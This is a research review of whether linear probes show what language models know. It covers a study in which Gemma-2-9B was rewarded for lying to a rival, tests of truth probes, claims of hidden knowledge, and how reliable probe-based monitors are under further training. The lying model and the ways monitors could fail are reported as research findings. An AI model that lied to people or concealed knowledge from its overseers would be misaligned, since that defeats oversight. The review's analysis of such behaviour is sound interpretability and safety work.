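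Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing this game until it lied to the rival every time. A probe trained to read the true bit at the final layer, using only ally trials, had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth. The first probe had in effect learned to predict the prescribed answer.

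This doesn't always happen. For two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, ally-only probes scored 0.82 and 0.97 on rival trials. In a Llama model, two probes that were both perfect on ally trials scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. So good performance on honest answers doesn't determine how a probe will behave when the model lies.

The mixed probe scored perfectly, but it had about twice as many examples, including labelled lies. The prompt also contains the bit, so the probe may be decoding a retained copy of the input. Jayabahu claims that the truth remains decodable but does not claim that the model uses it.

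### Taking a truth probe apart

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested which parts of a truth probe matter to a model's answers. They applied the probe from *Truth is Universal* to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, with prompts that told the model to judge factual statements incorrectly. To divide the probe into parts, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of learned directions, called features, of which only a few are active at a time:

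h ≈ Σ f_i d_i

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, and f_i is its strength on the current input. The probe's score is roughly Σ f_i (w · d_i). They ranked 16,384 features twice, first by |w · d_i|, their alignment with the probe, and then by how much a small change in f_i shifts the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two top-16 lists shared two features, and the two top-200 lists shared 22.

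They then subtracted groups of features from the activations. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing 16 features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random features changed 1%. On held-out data, with 28 features per group, removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random ones, so the gap between the first two groups was smaller. The model kept answering "True" or "False" throughout.

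Random features are a weak control because removing them hardly altered the output probabilities. The 16 features most aligned with the probe are a better control. Removing them changed only about half as many answers as removing the shared features did, even though it took away more of the activation's length (13.9% against 5.7%).

The paper's title makes the probe sound less relevant to behaviour than the results suggest. Removing the probe direction changed 18.1% of answers. Tiwari and colleagues also chose 16 features by their contribution to the probe's score, which takes into account how active they are. Removing these features changed 17.6% of answers. A feature can be closely aligned with a probe but almost never active, so alignment alone is a poor guide to which features contribute most to the probe's score.

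In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". Tiwari and colleagues see this consistency as a sign that the features are causal. But the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, so if the 90 changed answers had been picked at random, about 80 would have gone from "True" to "False".

The drop in accuracy from 40.3% to 33.0% is more informative. It means that about 74 of the 90 changes turned a right answer into a wrong one. Random changes would have altered right answers only about half as often, so the features seem to carry information about truth.

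However, removing the features did not make the model honest. If the model lied by reversing an internal judgement, weakening the signal that a statement is true should have made it answer "True" more often, but it answered "False" more often. The features therefore seem to support the answer "True" directly, which is closer to the view that a probe tracks the answer the model is about to give. This inference is tentative because the model followed the instruction to lie only part of the time.

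### A claim that models know answers they don't give

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) argue that language models encode correct answers to causal questions but fail to state them. They used 80 questions from the benchmark CLadder whose text contradicts common sense, for example by stipulating that smoking prevents lung cancer. In models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, a linear probe was right at least 97% of the time, while the models' "Yes" or "No" answers were right 35% to 53% of the time.

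Ding and Zhang trained the probe only on questions that agree with common sense, which is a reasonable test of transfer. They also ran a control task that gave each cause–effect pair a random label, and selectivity was 30 to 36 points. But a question and its reversal, such as whether smoking causes cancer and whether cancer causes smoking, got the same random label, so the control can't detect a probe that relies on the form of the question. They acknowledge that their labels are partly confounded with question format. They report neither a text-only floor nor a probe on an untrained network. Both would help, because the probe is almost as accurate on the smallest model as on the largest.

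To deal with the confound, they built six families of controlled questions. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, both the probe and the model's stated answers were right on all six, so these questions show no gap between the two. When they left two families with matching wording out of the probe's training, its accuracy on one of them fell to 8% while the model still answered every question correctly, so on that family, at least, the model was not relying on what the probe read.

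Their interventions are also less conclusive than they appear:

- **Erasure.** In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, they removed one direction, found from the differences between questions and their reversals. This reduced the difference in the model's output between the two by 96%, compared with almost nothing for a random direction. But they did this on 30 pairs that agree with common sense, not on the questions where the model goes wrong. Erasing the label with LEACE reduced the difference by only 22%, so most of the 96% seems to come from something other than the information the probe reads.
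- **Moving one coordinate.** Setting the activation's value along this direction to a typical value for commonsense questions changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points. The two kinds of question differed by only half a standard deviation along it, and the sample was too small to rule out a change of 10 points.
- **Copying the whole activation.** On 42 questions the model got wrong, they replaced the final token's activation with one from a commonsense question it got right. This corrected 24 answers, against 13 with a random donor. They made the swap after the last layer, where the activation fully determines the next token, so the model simply gave the donor's answer. The test can't show that the model had the right answer to its own question.

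The best evidence for their claim is that the 7B model was right 99% to 100% of the time when the question was rephrased as a choice between "A causes B" and "B causes A". However, in at least one version of this test the correct option was always listed first, so a model that always chose the first option would also score 100% on that version. A direct test would swap only the probe's direction between a question and its reversal and check whether the answer reverses too, but Ding and Zhang don't report one.

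Xun (2026), in *Located but Not Releasable*, took a similar claim further in a transformer of only 25.7 million parameters. The model answers causal questions by following a misleading correlation, even though a probe can decode the causal structure. Xun set the success criteria in advance. Transplanting activations at the evidence tokens changed behaviour 89% as much as zeroing out the evidence did. Adding a linear direction at the same place reduced the model's bias from 0.38 to 0.26, far short of the 0.08 target. The transplant is measured against a run without the misleading evidence, so it mainly shows where that evidence takes effect. It gives less support to the claim that the model began using the causal information the probe had found.

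## What it takes for encoded information to be knowledge

Whether a model knows an answer it doesn't give depends partly on what knowing is, which no experiment can settle. Philosophers usually begin with the weaker notion of representation. The most permissive view of representation, which is far too permissive to be an account of knowledge, is that a state represents whatever it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. On this view, a successful probe is direct evidence of what a language model represents, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out. But the view also makes a person's heart rate a representation of their excitement, as Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and usability*. It would even make an untrained transformer represent every fact that its input determines, since different prompts almost never produce the same activations.

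### Information, use and the possibility of error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a network's activations represent a property: they carry information about the property, the network uses that information to perform a given task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding calls these criteria building blocks for a theory, not necessary and sufficient conditions, and turns each into a test.

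A successful probe shows that the activations carry the information. To test whether the network uses it, the researcher edits an activation so that every plausible probe predicts the property with less certainty, while probes for other properties give the same predictions as before. If the output gets worse, the network was using the information. Testing every plausible probe guards against an edit that deletes one copy of the information and leaves another. Harding doesn't settle which probes are plausible stand-ins for the later layers, and in practice nobody can check that an edit preserves every other property.

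The test for misrepresentation works in the opposite direction. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. If the researcher is right, editing the activation until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should correct the error.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, drops the misrepresentation criterion. Someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, so failure need not come from a faulty representation. And a map that gets only the highways right is good enough for a driver who stays on them. Harding's test for use has a related problem. A model that lies may need information about the truth to avoid saying it. If the task is to answer correctly, removing that information could improve the model's score, and the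 test would wrongly indicate that the model hadn't used it. A safer test is whether the output changes in the way you would predict from the information's content.

Yetman's examples are less damaging to the criterion itself, which requires only that error be possible. Baker and colleagues describe a person whose prism glasses flip the visual image, so that the person reaches left for an object on the right. The person's visual system carries as much information as before, so a purely informational view gives no grounds for saying that it misrepresents where the object is. Yetman also worries that knowledge can't be false and so would fail the criterion. But the same kind of internal state could be wrong on another occasion, and then it wouldn't be knowledge.

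### The same inference in brain imaging

Neuroscientists have debated the same question about brains. They train linear classifiers on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans of brain activity to tell what a person is looking at. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) use the name "decoder's dictum" for the principle that successful decoding is strong evidence of what the activity represents, and they argue that the principle is false.

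Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the case for the dictum from the idea that the brain has to decode its own signals. If one group of neurons reads another by adding up weighted inputs, a linear classifier does roughly what the next stage of the brain could do, so information the classifier can extract is probably available to the brain too. Researchers already reject this inference for nonlinear classifiers, which are powerful enough to extract information the brain couldn't use. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" as well, because they exploit any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain does.

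Their best evidence comes from brain areas whose function is known from other methods. Most cells in the visual area V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in the primary visual cortex, V1. But in one study, classifiers identified motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+. A bias in how early visual areas respond to direction appears to explain the difference. Decoding can also miss a representation. In macaques, classifiers could not decode the identity of faces from fMRI scans of areas where single-neuron recordings show that identity is strongly represented.

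Some of this doesn't apply to language models. A voxel combines the activity of many neurons, whereas researchers can record a model's activations exactly. But a classifier still uses any information that helps it predict, so even with perfect recordings, a probe can rely on a copy of the information that no later layer uses.

One could defend the dictum by saying that decoding only has to be evidence of representation, and that a few misleading areas don't make it a poor guide in general. That is a fair objection to calling the dictum simply false, though the V1 result shows that better decoding need not mean better evidence of representation. Ritchie and colleagues also consider the reply that no working scientist believes the dictum. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), who are prominent in the field, do define representation by what downstream regions use to produce successful behaviour.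 But *Canonical template tracking* (2023) still stated that above-chance decoding "informs us of the *content* of brain representations".

A more promising reply ties decoding to behaviour. In one experiment, people judged the shapes of objects. A classifier could read an object's category from activity in the lateral occipital cortex when they answered correctly but not when they made mistakes. Its accuracy in earlier visual areas did not differ this way. Ritchie and colleagues think even this is insufficient, because an area can carry information that merely correlates with what the brain uses. They prefer to predict behaviour from the structure of the activity. For example, people categorise an object faster when its activity pattern lies further from the classifier's boundary. This is better evidence, but it is still a correlation. Researchers who study language models can intervene on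 the model instead.

Baker and colleagues, including Kriegeskorte, come closest to defending decoding. They distinguish representations as information, as usable and as used, and hold that none of these notions is more correct than the others. Linear decoding can show that information is in a usable format, given assumptions about what later stages can read. This helps explain how a system could perform a task, but explaining how it actually does so requires evidence that it uses the information. On this view, decoding is worthwhile but does not support the dictum's stronger inference.

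Intervention doesn't remove every ambiguity. In *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, Gessell, Geib and De Brigard imagine a set of pictures in which all the living things are small and all the non-living things are large. A classifier trained on these pictures to separate living from non-living would be identical to one trained to separate small from large. Adding pictures of large animals would distinguish the two properties, but some other property might always coincide with the label. An intervention can separate two such properties only if they predict different behaviour.

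### Information that is idle for now

There are good reasons not to require that a model use information when a researcher tests it. One is that whether the model uses it depends on the task. The texture of a maze's walls is irrelevant to a rat looking for the exit, but it matters if the rat tries to climb out. Likewise, a model reading "Marie has just moved to Lyon" may encode that Lyon is in France without this affecting the next word it predicts. If the next sentence is a question about what language her neighbours speak, the same information may determine the answer.

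Harding's criteria would count the country as represented for one task and not for the other. Yetman objects that this loses much of the point of talking about representations. Having a map of Toronto explains how someone can get between any two points in the city, not just how they made one trip. Yetman therefore asks whether the system can exploit the information, and whether doing so enables robust behaviour related to what the information is about. Carrying information is still not enough. A map carries information about the inks at the factory that printed it, but people who navigate by it don't do anything related to ink, so on this account it doesn't represent the inks.

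Requiring a disposition to use information under some natural condition therefore answers the objection from task-relativity. This disposition is unusually easy to test for in transformers. In a model that processes text from left to right, the activations on a passage don't depend on the question that follows, so a researcher can change France to Italy in the activations on the sentence about Marie, using values from other ordinary inputs, and then try many questions. The answer about language should change from French to Italian, while an answer about whether Marie has moved should stay the same. If no relevant question produces the predicted change, the claim that the model is disposed to use the information there has no support.

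The researcher should fix the questions in advance, because trying different ones until one works could succeed by chance. Prompts with many labelled examples are also a poor choice, because they might train the model to use information it wouldn't normally use.

People also know things they aren't acting on, as someone cooking dinner still knows their postcode. Baker and colleagues point out that neurons in working memory may hold information that never affects behaviour because it turns out not to matter. They suggest counting this information as used by the memory system. Treating knowledge as a disposition is a simpler way to explain the postcode case, since the cook could give the postcode if asked.

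Concealment is a harder case, because a model might withhold an answer whenever it is asked an ordinary question. It could still be using the answer it withholds. In Jayabahu's game, a model that always tells its rival the wrong bit has to use the right bit. Swapping the decodable bit between two trials would test whether the lie depends on the copy that the probe reads. If a model gives the same evasion whatever the truth is, researchers need to find some other behaviour that depends on the truth, such as a choice or a plan. Without such behaviour, they have little reason to say that the model is concealing knowledge rather than carrying information it doesn't use.

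The hardest objection is that information a model doesn't use today may become usable after light fine-tuning. For example, Garcia retrained a few output weights, and counting improved sharply. Baker and colleagues note that fine-tuning only requires a model to contain the right information in a usable format, whether or not the original model used it.

A researcher could test whether the information was already there by fine-tuning the model to answer questions about some facts, then asking it about others that the training never mentioned. As a control, the researcher could fine-tune a copy that had never learned those other facts in the same way. If only the original improves on them, the facts came from the weights it had before fine-tuning. Even then, the fine-tuned model, not the original, has the disposition to give the answers. Someone who could understand Portuguese after a week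 of lessons doesn't understand it now. It seems better to say that training made the information usable than that the model already knew the answer. The boundary isn't sharp, though, especially if one or two examples are enough to make the information usable, and Yetman deliberately leaves open how to interpret "can exploit".

### From representing a truth to knowing it

Meeting these conditions would show that something is a representation, but Yetman takes no position on whether representations in language models amount to knowledge. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for something like belief, each of which a model can meet to different degrees. The representation should be accurate where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. It should be coherent, so that rewording a sentence doesn't change the belief and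 negating the sentence reverses it. The same way of decoding the representation should work across subjects, and the model should use the representation in producing its output.

None of these is enough alone. A direction that represents "true and easy to verify online" instead of "true" could be accurate on any practical test set, because researchers need statements whose truth they can check. Knowledge is also usually thought to require more than true belief. Baker and colleagues mention justification or the exercise of intellectual virtues, but a probe's score doesn't show how a model came to have its belief. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable instead of accurate, but chose accuracy partly because it is much easier to test.

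### Monitoring, explaining and crediting a model

How much this matters depends on what the probe is for. Monitoring a model requires only a probe that stays accurate in the conditions where it will run. Ritchie and colleagues draw a comparison with brain–machine interfaces, whose engineers decode signals to move a cursor or an artificial limb and needn't care whether their method resembles the brain's. A probe that reads a correlate the model doesn't use can work just as well until conditions change. Truth probes like Azaria and Mitchell's broke down on negated statements, so they might have been adequate for monitoring plain statements but not ordinary text.

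Further training is another risk, because it can alter an unused correlate without visibly changing behaviour. Information the model uses is somewhat safer, since removing it should affect what the model does, though training can still move it to another direction. So evidence of use helps with monitoring, though it isn't required. Either way, the probe needs retesting after each round of training.

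Explaining a model's behaviour requires evidence that the model uses the information. In the image models that count objects, a monitor could read the total from the objects' final-layer activations, but those activations can't explain the answer because they no longer affect it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* adds that swapping activations also gives limited evidence, because an activation that changes the answer when swapped might carry the count or merely pass on some intermediate signal.

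Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. They cite experiments on zebra finches in which temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts the birds' song immediately, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate disruption occurred partly because the sudden silencing disturbed downstream circuits, so it was a poor guide to what the region itself does. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component is supposed to perform, then predicting which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave unchanged.

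Crediting a model with knowing more than it says requires that the answer come from the model rather than the probe, and that it be available to the model's own computation. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) addresses the first requirement with a task in which a model reads a list of an ant's moves on a grid and judges a proposed final position. The wrong positions are the true endpoints of other paths, so the proposed position alone doesn't reveal whether it is correct, and a control given only the position scored 0.500. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the model's own preference between the two verdicts. On long paths, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54.

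The result for short paths suggests that the activations contain more of the answer than the output reveals. The probe itself might be combining the moves with the proposed position, but then one would expect it to do better on long paths too. The comparison still doesn't show that the model can use the extra information. To show that, one would have to change the information and see whether some other answer about the ant's position changed accordingly. The paper also found that when models write their own answers, ten simple features of the visible text match or beat the probes. Many claims of hidden knowledge in that setting may therefore need to be re-examined.

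Other studies use the word "knowledge" more loosely. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) uses "knowledge" for what one probe decodes about whether a maths problem is solvable, and "verbalization" for what another probe decodes about the model's stated view. *LUMOS* (2026) measures how much knowledge a model retains by the average score that a linear probe gives to correct answers. A probe that gave 0.9 to both right and wrong answers would do very well on this measure. The probe also receives both the question and the answer, so at best it shows that the model can recognise an answer, which is easier than producing one.

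*Inside-Out* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a model "perfectly knows" an answer but is very unlikely to generate it even once in repeated attempts. On a dispositional account, this could still be knowledge if the model used the answer in some other way, such as choosing it from a list or rejecting a false claim.

Another approach is to infer a model's beliefs from many of its responses, without a probe. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) does this and compares the inferred belief with the probability the model states in answer to a single question. For the best models, the stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the inferred belief, but for weaker models it was a much poorer summary. This method can't detect information that never affects a response, but the result suggests that the most capable models, at least on the cases tested, have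 few beliefs that guide their other answers but that they don't report when asked.
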